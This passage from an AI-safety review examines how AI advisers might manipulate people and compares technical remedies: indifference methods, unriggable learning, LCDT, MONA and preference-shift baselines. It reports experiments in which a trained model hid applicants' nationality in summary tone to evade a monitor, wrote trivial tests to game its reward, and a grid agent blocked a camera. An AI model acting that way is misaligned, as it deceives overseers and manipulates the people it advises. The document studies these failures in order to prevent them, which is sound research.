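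A system that plans on a false assumption can also make bad plans. Suppose the audit system can prepare for one of the two jobs before the instruction arrives, and preparing raises its chance of completing that job by 0.1. After the system's frank answer, the manager will choose the sample 70 per cent of the time. Preparing for the sample would therefore raise the system's overall chance of success by 0.07, while preparing for the full audit would raise it by only 0.03. But under its objective, the system treats the chance of a sample as 40 per cent, so it prepares for the full audit.

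### Making an agent indifferent

Earlier proposals tried to make an agent indifferent to particular events by adjusting its reward. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies several of them to an imaginary robot at a concert. The robot hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, the robot guesses a visitor's age correctly two times in three, and staff check 1 per cent of visitors. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification or if staff catch a wrong decision about a wristband. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

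If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look adult, it scores about 0.50 points per visitor. If it gives them to everyone, it scores 0.99. It therefore hands out wristbands to children so that it can sell them drinks, much as the audit system slants its answer to get an easier job. Three of the remedies work as follows:

- **Policy counterfactual.** The reward for serving a drink depends on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. That depends on the visitor's age, which the robot can't change.
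- **Effective disbelief.** The robot's score counts only when staff check the visitor, so it behaves as if they always will.
- **Corrective reward.** When the robot moves from the door to the bar, it receives the difference between what it could still have earned under its old reward and what it expects to earn under the new one. Extra wristbands raise its expected earnings at the bar but reduce this payment by the same amount.

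Each remedy has a weakness. With the policy counterfactual, staff can no longer control the robot through the wristbands, because it would still have a reason to serve a drunk adult if they took his away. An agent that disbelieves in an event will bet against it at any odds and make no preparations for it. If the robot ever found out that staff had skipped a visitor, it would also have no reason to prefer one action over another with that visitor, because every action would score the same. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the robot would lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward, so it has no reason to keep that safeguard.

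Indifference is also a much weaker property than corrigibility. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses its shutdown button won't talk its programmers out of pressing it, but it also won't repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to avoid such manipulation and to repair the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later work would produce agents that actively help people guide them.

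### Learning what people want without steering the answer

An agent may have to find out its goal from people while it is already acting. If some goals are easier to achieve than others, it can gain by influencing what people tell it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would prevent this:

- A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change the goal it expects to learn, on average, by acting differently. In symbols, E[R | π] is the same for every policy π, where R is the reward function that the agent ends up with.
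- A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), where h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds, in terms of expected goals, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

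The main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A child who wants to be a banker gets 10 points from becoming one, and a child who wants to be a doctor gets 1 point from becoming one.

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent | Riggable |
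| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The odds are even with both parents, but their answers may differ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents always agree | None, because both would reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |

In the riggable case, the child will ask the mother even if doing so loses it a point. It ends up with 9 points instead of 1, although losing the point makes the outcome worse whichever career is right. An agent may also refuse to learn. In a simulated version, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that asks neither of them treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The agent learned to avoid its parents and go straight for the money. It calculated that this was worth 4.9 points, but the value by the correct standard was −0.1.

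Making a process unriggable is not enough to rule out manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal, so that it gets a point when its opponent wins. Either way, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

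Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent must follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write those instructions itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it instead had to follow the instructions that someone would have put there if the agent had never been switched on. Similarly, the audit system could aim to do what the manager would have asked for after a neutral answer.

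This protection conflicts with keeping people in control. The researchers warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to work out a great deal in advance. A manager who later changed their mind for a good reason could not redirect a system still following the imaginary instruction. Someone must also define "asking" and "parent" in terms the machine can apply.

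### Planning as if nobody will react

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* begins with the difficulty of defining deception, which is similar to the difficulty of defining manipulation. Ideally, designers would forbid only deceptive behaviour and allow everything else that makes an AI competent, but they lack a good definition of deception. LCDT, which Evan Hubinger helped develop, is an attempt to prevent deception without one.

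An agent using ordinary causal decision theory traces the effects of each possible action through a causal model and picks the one with the best expected result. An LCDT agent first deletes the last arrow in every path from its decision to another agent's decision. It then plans as if no other agent would respond to what it does. In the audit, it would expect the same instruction whatever it said, so slanting its answer would gain it nothing.

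This works without a list of delicate variables, but designers still have to say what counts as an agent. The deletion also applies to the system's own later decisions, which count as another agent's. The system therefore can't plan for its present choice to affect later ones, and most useful tasks take several steps. It also has no reason to ask the manager a clarifying question if it assumes the question can't affect the reply.

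### Rewarding one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so training can reinforce an early action that spoils a later evaluation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

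The researchers prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. They compared ordinary and MONA training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its code was better. The researchers ran each method ten times. To leave room for improvement, they had told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, which they admit may have affected how it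 learned.

The second setting is closer to manipulation. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English woman than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA decided about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

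The monitor mattered less than it seems, because the model still concealed nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality. This was probably because its earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention such things.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so they could score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

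MONA failed when the researchers changed how they estimated an action's usefulness. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scored the summary by the copy's decision. Because approval now depended on the outcome, the model being trained learned to steer the copy by adjusting the tone of its summaries. This is much like slanting an answer to get a particular decision from someone.

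If developers train the audit system with MONA and treat its answer and the audit as separate steps, the gain from an easier job can't reinforce the slant, but the overseer's approval can. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its current step, and that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, which needs only a single reply. MONA would therefore probably have done little to stop the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained from manipulating users, because those users rated the short conversations themselves.

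MONA also reduces performance somewhat, because a system can't learn plans whose value the overseer fails to see. The researchers did not recommend it for early 2025 systems. They add that removing an incentive from training doesn't remove goals a model acquired in some other way. This limit applies to every method that changes only training.

### Checking what a system intends

A trained system may not pursue the goal in its designers' diagram, so they also need to check what it does. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formally defined intention and deception in papers from 2023 and 2024 that also use causal models. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is part of why it acted as it did, meaning that some other action would have served it just as well if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. An agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false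 that it doesn't believe itself.

Suppose the manager would give the easy instruction 80 per cent of the time whatever the system said. The neutral answer would then also score 0.82, and the system would have no need to slant its answer. By this definition, a system intends to affect the instruction if it slants its answer to gain the extra points, but not if it does so only because it has picked up a habit of complaining about audits.

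An auditor could apply Carroll and colleagues' test for intent here by telling the system that the manager has already made a final decision, or by making the full audit the easier job. If the slant disappears or changes direction, the system was probably slanting its answer to get a particular instruction. To establish deception, the auditor also needs evidence of what the system believes. For example, if a booking chatbot tells a customer that a ticket is confirmed but keeps searching for tickets when it plans the rest of the trip, it is acting as though its statement were false. These experiments can give misleading results if the system recognises that it is being tested.

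Neither definition captures manipulation. The prosecutor who chose his investigation to win convictions intended to affect the judge's verdict, but he didn't deceive her. A doctor who explains a risk so that a patient will take the tablets also intends to affect a decision, and most people would call that good advice.

Armstrong suggested in 2018 that manipulation might have a simple definition even though deception doesn't. He thought manipulation aims at outcomes the manipulator prefers, so designers could prevent at least some kinds by specifying outcomes that the AI must not aim at. Deception is harder to define because a statement's effect depends on how the listener's mind works, and a false statement sometimes makes a person's beliefs more accurate. For example, a pupil who learns that the Earth is a sphere is better informed than before, although the Earth is slightly flattened. Under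 Ward's definition, a teacher who knows about the flattening and wants the pupil to believe the Earth is a sphere has deceived the pupil.

Armstrong may be right that "don't aim at this outcome" is simple, but it is useful only if designers can say which outcomes an adviser is allowed to aim at.

### Influence that nobody aimed at

Removing an incentive doesn't prevent harmful side effects. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) call a delicate variable "stable" if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Their method is safe only for stable variables.

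Path-specific objectives slowed the change in readers' interests on the toy news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, where readers grow more interested in whatever topics the site shows them. The objectives did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some change in interests, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics. The experiment also helped explain why moving recommenders between copies of the site had failed. Moving them slowed learning at first, which reduced the change, but it eventually made them more accurate, and interests then changed even further.

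Armstrong's comparison of such leftover influence to a random walk is therefore too optimistic in some cases. A random walk has no preferred direction, but the news site consistently pushed readers towards what they already liked. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A recommender whose only objective is to interest the user would then radicalise them, even though doing so does not serve that objective.

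The audit system could do something similar. Suppose a short answer leaves out the reasons for a full audit but saves the system 0.01 points of effort. With the instruction held at its neutral distribution, the short answer scores 0.67 and the complete one 0.66, so the system will always choose the short answer. Although it isn't trying to steer managers, they are no better informed than if it were, and they will order fewer full audits than they would with complete information.

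This is a good reason not to rely on incentives alone. It doesn't make the methods useless, because a system that isn't trying to steer people won't search for new ways to do it when an old one stops working. Armstrong calls such techniques "training wheels" that might make AI advisers safer while people use them to work out something better.

### The good explainer

The most basic objection is that a useful adviser has to care about its effect on people. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers an AI that gives people relevant information but has no stake in what they end up wanting. He thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover and explain surprising truths, and he doubts that an AI with brain-like motivation can explain something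 unfamiliar without caring whether the listener understands. It has to notice where people are confused and look for clearer explanations, which means it is optimising their beliefs, and beliefs are entangled with desires.

One reply is that an explainer can aim at understanding without aiming at a conclusion. The manager's understanding and the manager's instruction are separate nodes in the diagram, so designers can reward the system for the first and hold the second at its neutral distribution. Suppose they question the manager about both audits after the conversation. The manager gets 90 per cent of the questions right after a neutral answer and 50 per cent right after a slanted one. If the designers add w times this test score to the system's reward, the totals are:

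| | Neutral answer | Slanted answer | When the neutral answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction counts | 0.66 + 0.9w | 0.82 + 0.5w | Only if w is above 0.4 |
| Instruction held at neutral | 0.66 + 0.9w | 0.66 + 0.5w | If w is above 0 |

A small reward for understanding is enough once the system has no stake in the instruction. The explanation may still change what the manager decides, as good advice often does, but the system isn't rewarded for moving the decision in any particular direction.

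This reply is only as good as the test. If all the questions were about cost and delay, the slanted answer might well produce the higher score. Somebody has to decide what a well-informed manager should know, and Armstrong's valet had the same difficulty with the photograph albums. The separation is also weaker when learning a fact changes what a person cares about, as it may for someone who learns how pigs suffer.

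Another reply is to let users decide what the system may influence, and for how long. The system could aim to improve the user's understanding of the question they asked, and get no reward for anything that happens after the conversation. A manager who asks what each audit involves has invited the system to influence their views on that subject only. The system might still gradually shift the manager's views over many conversations, but it would have no reason to plan this.

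This limit is a serious drawback for Byrnes's purpose because people can't ask about problems they haven't noticed. If the sample leaves out foreign suppliers and the manager doesn't know it, a good adviser will mention it unasked. The limit is also little help to the billionaire who asks what makes a charity good, because he has invited influence on his values and there is no agreed list of correct answers to test his understanding against. Byrnes's objection is therefore fairly weak for factual questions people know to ask, but strong for advice about what to value and for discoveries nobody expects.

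### The judgements that remain

Designers still have to decide which variables to treat as delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a complicated ethical decision. If designers protect only the manager's instruction, the system may still gain by flattering the manager into renewing its contract. If they protect everything about the manager, including whether the manager finds the answers useful, the system has no reason to be helpful. They need to separate loyalty that a service earns from loyalty it gets by exploiting people. In their news-site experiment, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that recommenders may build loyalty but should not try to change preferences.

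A neutral distribution removes the incentive to slant even if designers estimate it wrongly. In the audit, if they assume that the manager gives the easy instruction with probability p, both answers score 0.5 + 0.4p, whatever the value of p. The choice of distribution matters when the system makes other decisions that depend on the instruction, such as which job to prepare for. It matters more if designers penalise a system for changing someone's preferences, because they then judge the person's real choices against the neutral distribution.

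## Can manipulation be measured against what the person would otherwise have wanted?

The neutral distribution in the audit example is a baseline, an imagined course of events that designers compare with what really happens. They used it there to remove an incentive, but other researchers use a baseline to define manipulation. They compare what a person wants after dealing with an AI system with what that person would otherwise have wanted, and treat the difference as a sign of manipulation.

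Whether an influence is judged manipulative depends on the baseline. Suppose a system recommends a true film about pig farming, and the film raises the weight a viewer gives to animal suffering from 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the baseline is what she would have valued had the system done nothing, the film has shifted her values by 0.3 and the system deserves a penalty. But suppose she would have settled on 0.6 after thinking about the question for as long as she liked. The film has then brought her closer to her own considered view, from 0.4 away to 0.1 away, and recommending it looks like good advice.

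### Doing nothing

Harms's stopgap, which penalises any change to the user's values, uses the do-nothing baseline. In 2024 he wrote it as a formula:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and V is the person's values. "Sim" compares the probability distributions of the person's values under each policy. It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Empowerment is the change in the person's power under π compared with π₀, so the top of the fraction exceeds 1 only if the system makes the person less powerful.

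Harms measures a person's power by how much better the outcome suits their values when they act on those values than when they act on others picked at random. In his example, a queen rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she usually orders her favourite. If her servants always bring what she orders, her power is about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her preferences from her body language, she always gets pizza but her power is zero, because her orders make no difference. Her power is also zero if a system gets her to order pizza regardless of what she wants. The formula therefore covers some manipulation that doesn't change the person's values.

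To apply it to the film, suppose the viewer either wants to give up meat or doesn't, and the film raises the probability that she does from 20 to 50 per cent. Harms suggests e^(−D) as one similarity function, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.223, so the similarity is 0.8. If the film doesn't reduce her power, its manipulation score is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. A doctored film with the same effect on her values would get the same score, unless it also reduced her power.

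Harms admitted this fault from the beginning, but it doesn't completely rule out showing the film. He scores a policy's overall corrigibility by multiplying empowerment by similarity, so showing the film can still be worthwhile if it increases the viewer's power by at least a quarter more than an alternative that leaves her values alone.

A reader pointed out a worse problem: the system couldn't protect anyone from manipulation by other people. Suppose that if the system did nothing, advertisements for meat would lower the viewer's weight from 0.2 to 0.1, making 0.1 the baseline. A system that blocks the advertisements gets a penalty for leaving her at 0.2, while one that lets them through doesn't. Harms agreed and added that in the extreme case the system might manipulate people on behalf of outsiders who would otherwise have influenced them.

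Harms thinks it helps to make the comparison over a very short time. For example, the system might have a one in 10^30 chance of freezing each minute. The baseline is then what the person would value if the system froze for that minute, which is usually almost exactly what they value now, so blocking the advertisements carries no penalty. But the short baseline offers less protection against slow influence, because the penalty grows roughly with the square of each shift. If the system raised the probability that the viewer wants to give up meat by one percentage point at a time, 30 steps would take her from 20 to 50 per cent for a total score of about 0.007, compared with 0.25 for the film. Harms also considered adding a penalty for manipulating the person's past and future selves, but he hasn't worked out the details.

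Harms withdrew his formula for corrigibility in 2025 and now regards it as a cautionary tale, because he had found a dangerous mistake in its measure of power. The measure subtracts one expected value from another. In the first, the person's action expresses values they don't hold, and in the second, their action and values match. A system that can observe both the action and the values could therefore raise its score by obeying people when the two don't match and making the world terrible by almost any standard when they do. People usually act on their own values, so the system would usually make the world terrible.

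The mistake doesn't affect the comparison of values with a do-nothing baseline, but it removes the only part of the formula that might have distinguished a true film from a doctored one. Even before he found the mistake, Harms thought developers would do better to train a system on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour than on his equations.

### Natural drift

People's values change without any help from AI systems. If the viewer's friends are becoming vegetarians, she might reach a weight of 0.35 within a year whatever the system does. Relative to that baseline, a film that leaves her at 0.5 moves her by 0.15, and a system that keeps her at 0.2 by cutting her off from her friends moves her just as far.

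Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured a recommender's influence against what users would otherwise have wanted. They trained a model on records of the items a recommender offered its users and the items they chose. The model infers each user's preferences from these choices and predicts how those preferences would change under a different recommender, so a company could check a new design before releasing it.

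As a baseline, the researchers used the preferences that users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random, which they call "natural preference shifts". They then measured the departure from this baseline as

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ*]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that point, and uₜ* is what those preferences would have been under the baseline. Each product gives the item's value to the user. Suppose a user values a political video at 0.8 but would have valued it at only 0.3 after a random feed. That choice adds 0.5 to the total. The measure mainly registers changes that make the recommender's own content more appealing, which are the changes it has a reason to cause.

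The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences lay along a single line. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences to one point on that line. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. When users were shown random items, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' metric, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than a recommender penalised for departing from the baseline. The penalised recommender still produced engagement. The learned model also predicted preference changes almost as well as a method given the exact workings of the simulated users.

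This is good evidence that designers can calculate such a baseline and train a system to stay near it. It is weaker evidence about people, because the simulated users followed a model of preference change from earlier research, and Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence recommenders have in practice. A random feed is also only a rough substitute for having no recommender, since someone without one might read a newspaper or go for a walk. The researchers treat natural change as unlikely to go badly wrong, without claiming that it is good, and they accept that using it as a baseline will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders.

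It may also be impossible to observe what someone wants without changing it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people often form their preferences when asked about them. Their answers vary with whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. People also tend to like an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. Two designers who questioned the same viewer in different ways could therefore get different baselines, and her answers might affect what she wants next. This matters less for strong preferences, since a viewer who has campaigned against factory farming for years will probably give much the same answer however she is asked.

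### Unlimited reflection

Byrnes considers a baseline that leaves more room for good advice, which is what a person would eventually work out alone with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Under this baseline, a system counsels a person if it pushes them towards those conclusions and manipulates them if it pushes them away. He thinks the idea is worth considering, but in a footnote to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* he asks whether reflection has a definite result. Someone who thought for infinite time might go mad, in which case designers would have to decide where to stop. He also asks whether we would be happy with the result, and how many people would end up with true beliefs.

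If the viewer's reflection could lead to different places, there might be no single answer to whether the film manipulates her. Suppose she would end up at either 0.3 or 0.9, depending on which books she read first, and the film moves her from 0.2 to 0.5. She is now further from 0.3 but closer to 0.9, so the film counts as manipulation by the first standard and counsel by the second, even though her own reflection could have led her to either.

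Yudkowsky uses "coherent extrapolated volition" to mean what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A commenter on Byrnes's post agrees that it would separate help from manipulation if it existed, but suspects that it doesn't, because people are bundles of contradictory desires. Another commenter worries that the result of reflection is uncertain and poorly specified, but regards this as a limit on any attempt to idealise human values, with or without AI. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI created the problem, but a designer would still need a number to compare with 0.5.

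Even if reflection leads everyone to a single answer, the baseline has another weakness: it ignores how people are influenced. A doctored film that moved the viewer from 0.2 to 0.5 would bring her just as close to 0.6 as the true one. If the only test is whether influence moves people towards their considered views, lying to them for their own good counts as advice. An accurate film that temporarily moved her away from 0.6, perhaps by showing a well-run farm, would count as manipulation. Designers could add a rule against lying, but they would then be relying on a list of forbidden methods as well as a baseline.

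Byrnes also doubts that such a system would accept correction. If it acts on what the viewer would think after endless reflection, it may overrule what she says today. He wonders whether this is a definition of manipulation or a different project, in which a system learns human values in full and pursues them. He has no idea how to give this motive to the brain-like AI he studies.

### A vote among future selves

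If a person could develop in many directions, designers might consult all the people she could become. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, has an appendix on "avoiding subtle manipulation" that sketches a proposal of this kind. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who has low confidence in the summary, describes it roughly as follows:

1. For each action open to the AI system, consider the person's long-term future self if the system takes it.
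2. Let every future self question an honest AI about what would happen after each action.
3. Take an action only if the future selves as a group approve of it.

The person defines these future selves one step at a time. She chooses who counts as her near-term successor, which could be an AI she trusts more than herself, and that successor chooses the next one. She also chooses how to combine their opinions, and she can ignore any future self who has crazy beliefs or who came about through an obviously bad process.

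An extreme example is an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. If the system consulted only the self who had seen the advertisement, that self would enthusiastically approve. The proposal also consults the selves who would result from the many other actions the system could have taken, and most of them have never seen the advertisement. They ask the honest AI what the world would look like if the system showed it, learn that the world would be full of paperclips, and vote against showing it.

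The same commenter gives the example of cat and dog experiences whose effects start at 1/2 and halve each time. If each experience is as likely to favour dogs as cats, three of them produce eight possible selves, at ±1/8, ±3/8, ±5/8 and ±7/8. With more experiences, the possible selves spread evenly between −1 and +1. Their average is always zero, so most reasonable ways of combining their opinions leave the person where she began. A system that likes cats might arrange her experiences to produce a self who approves of the arrangement, but the other selves would outvote that one.

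Now suppose there is just one big experience, which moves her towards cats by 1, and that nothing could move her towards dogs. One future self has had the experience and is at 1, while the other hasn't and is at 0. The result depends on how much weight each gets:

| Reason for the weights | Weight on the self who had the experience | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Treat "eventually" and "never" as equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
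| Arranging the experience would be complicated and strange | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Protecting her from it would be complicated and strange | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With equal weights she ends up halfway, a position neither self holds. The commenter gives reasons for raising or lowering the weight, and the figures 0.1 and 0.9 illustrate them.

The pig film has the same structure if no other film would move the viewer in the opposite direction. Averaging equally over every available action doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how someone counts the actions. If the system can either show the film or not, the average weight is 0.35. If it can show the film on any of nine evenings or not at all, the average rises to 0.47, even though nothing about the viewer has changed.

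The proposal also assumes an AI that answers honestly, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is mainly about how to build one. According to the commenter, the report acknowledges many complications, including the choice of weights. The commenter expects the method to give "garbage outcomes" for extremely intelligent systems if it relied only on future humans, but thinks it might work in practice if people could hand over to a trustworthy AI before systems become that intelligent. The commenter recalls that Lukas Finnveden, who studied the idea further, came to think the sketch wouldn't be enough.

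Even if this approach works, the person may not feel in control. The system might refuse something she sincerely wants because most of the people she could have become would object. That refusal protects someone who has just seen the paperclip advertisement, but it would frustrate someone who had changed her mind for good reasons that few of those other versions of her had encountered.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

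Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways to decide which of a person's selves should judge a system. They start from a Markov decision process, the model of states, actions and rewards that Turner and colleagues used, and add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change θ as well as the outside state s, with probabilities

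T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The reward for a step, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on θ, so two selves can score the same step differently. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … compared with the system doing nothing. This definition includes good influence as well as bad.

In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially scores this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more of them at +100. If Bob scores each step by his preferences at the time, the system earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, which is more than it would earn by leaving him alone. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this "normatively ambiguous", meaning that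 no policy is best by the standards of every self the person could become.

We can't decide from the mathematics alone which Bob to believe. The same numbers could apply to a boy who hates his first piano lesson and is later delighted that his parents made him go. We side with the original Bob and the later pianist because we know something about conspiracy theories and music that isn't in the model.

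The eight objectives have different weaknesses:

| Objective | Whose judgement determines the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have been without the system | Gives up on improving on natural change, and some influence remains |
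| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave natural change as it was | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Still allows quick tricks, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

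Carroll and colleagues link several of these objectives to existing practice. Recommenders trained on clicks resemble the real-time objective. Training a language model on people's ratings resembles the final-reward objective, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. Path-specific objectives resemble the natural-shifts objective, and coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward.

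The initial reward scores a system by the person's original preferences, so the system gains nothing directly by altering them. It can still change those preferences as a side effect of satisfying them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his original ambition will urge him to write, which changes his preferences, and will then keep him in a life that he now scores at −10 per step.

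Adjusting how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. Converting Bob benefits the system only from the third step, so a shorter horizon would protect him. But clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. The researchers also consider simple cases in which a person has two possible selves and can't change back. They prove that, over a long enough period, the system will have an incentive to change the person if it can earn a higher average reward from the changed self than it could ever earn from the original.

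ParetoUD, which the researchers propose themselves, allows good influence without asking anyone to define it. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every self the person could become would rather have it than have the system do nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of self θ, and π₀ is again the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

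Suppose the film leads the viewer to stop eating pork, and she values the change at ten times her weight on animal suffering, minus 3 for the meals she misses. At a weight of 0.2 the change is worth −1 to her, and at 0.5 it is worth +2. Her selves disagree, so the system is not allowed to show the film. If she liked pork less and subtracted only 1 for the meals, the change would be worth +1 at the lower weight and +4 at the higher one, and the system would be allowed to show the film.

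This is a strong safeguard, since no self is worse off than it would be without the system. But every reachable self has a veto, so a system that can change people more has more selves to satisfy. If it could turn the viewer into someone who enjoys the suffering of pigs, that person's objection would stop it from showing the film. The future-selves proposal avoids such vetoes by letting the majority decide and excluding selves with a bad history, but it then needs rules for which histories are bad and how much each vote counts.

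Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, but one example is enough to show that an objective can fail. They also assumed that the designers knew all the person's possible preferences and how those preferences would change, so better data wouldn't remove the difficulty. The result doesn't rule out a better objective or show how often the failures would occur with real users. The researchers are cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

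### Legitimate change

In that model, a person can't directly say which changes to their own preferences they would welcome. Demski's idea of legitimacy starts from exactly that judgement. He bases it on the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed as a rule for how people should regard their own future opinions. In symbols,

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

If you learned that in a year you would consider a claim 60 per cent likely, you should consider it 60 per cent likely today. Demski compares this to watching a chess grandmaster. You can't predict the grandmaster's next move, but once you had seen it, you would play it yourself in the same position.

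The principle has well-known exceptions. Next month you will have forgotten what you had for lunch today, so you shouldn't defer to your later opinion about it. The same goes for opinions you would form while drunk or after someone had made you doubt your memory. Demski calls a process that changes your opinions legitimate if it respects the principle and illegitimate otherwise, and he extends the idea to preferences.

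Here we ask whether the viewer trusts what is about to change her opinion, rather than what her opinion would otherwise have been. Before she sees either film, we could describe how it was made and ask whether she would defer to the opinion she would hold after watching it. She might well say yes for an accurate film and no for a doctored one, although both would take her from 0.2 to 0.5. This separates the two films more directly than any of the other baselines, and she can answer without endless reflection.

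But the person's trust may be mistaken. A follower who believes that a cult leader is wise would happily defer to the opinions he will give her. The principle also permits influence by selective truth. The judge reasons correctly from the prosecutor's investigation, so she would be right to promise in advance to adopt whatever opinion she reaches from it. The principle therefore counts her change of opinion as legitimate, even though the prosecutor designed the investigation for his own benefit.

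Demski suggests using the idea in training by having a fast, capable system predict the conclusions a slow but trustworthy process would reach, such as people's opinions as they develop over time. The system would then have a reason not to manipulate people, because manipulation would spoil the process it is trying to predict. It would also have a reason to let people correct it, because their corrections carry information. This protection fails if the system wrongly judges a correction to be illegitimate.

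Demski leaves open what makes a process legitimate. Byrnes replied that "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulating", but he considers it a label for the complicated mixture of things people want when they learn from AI systems. It doesn't give him the precise definition he was looking for.

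## Can language models be trained not to manipulate?

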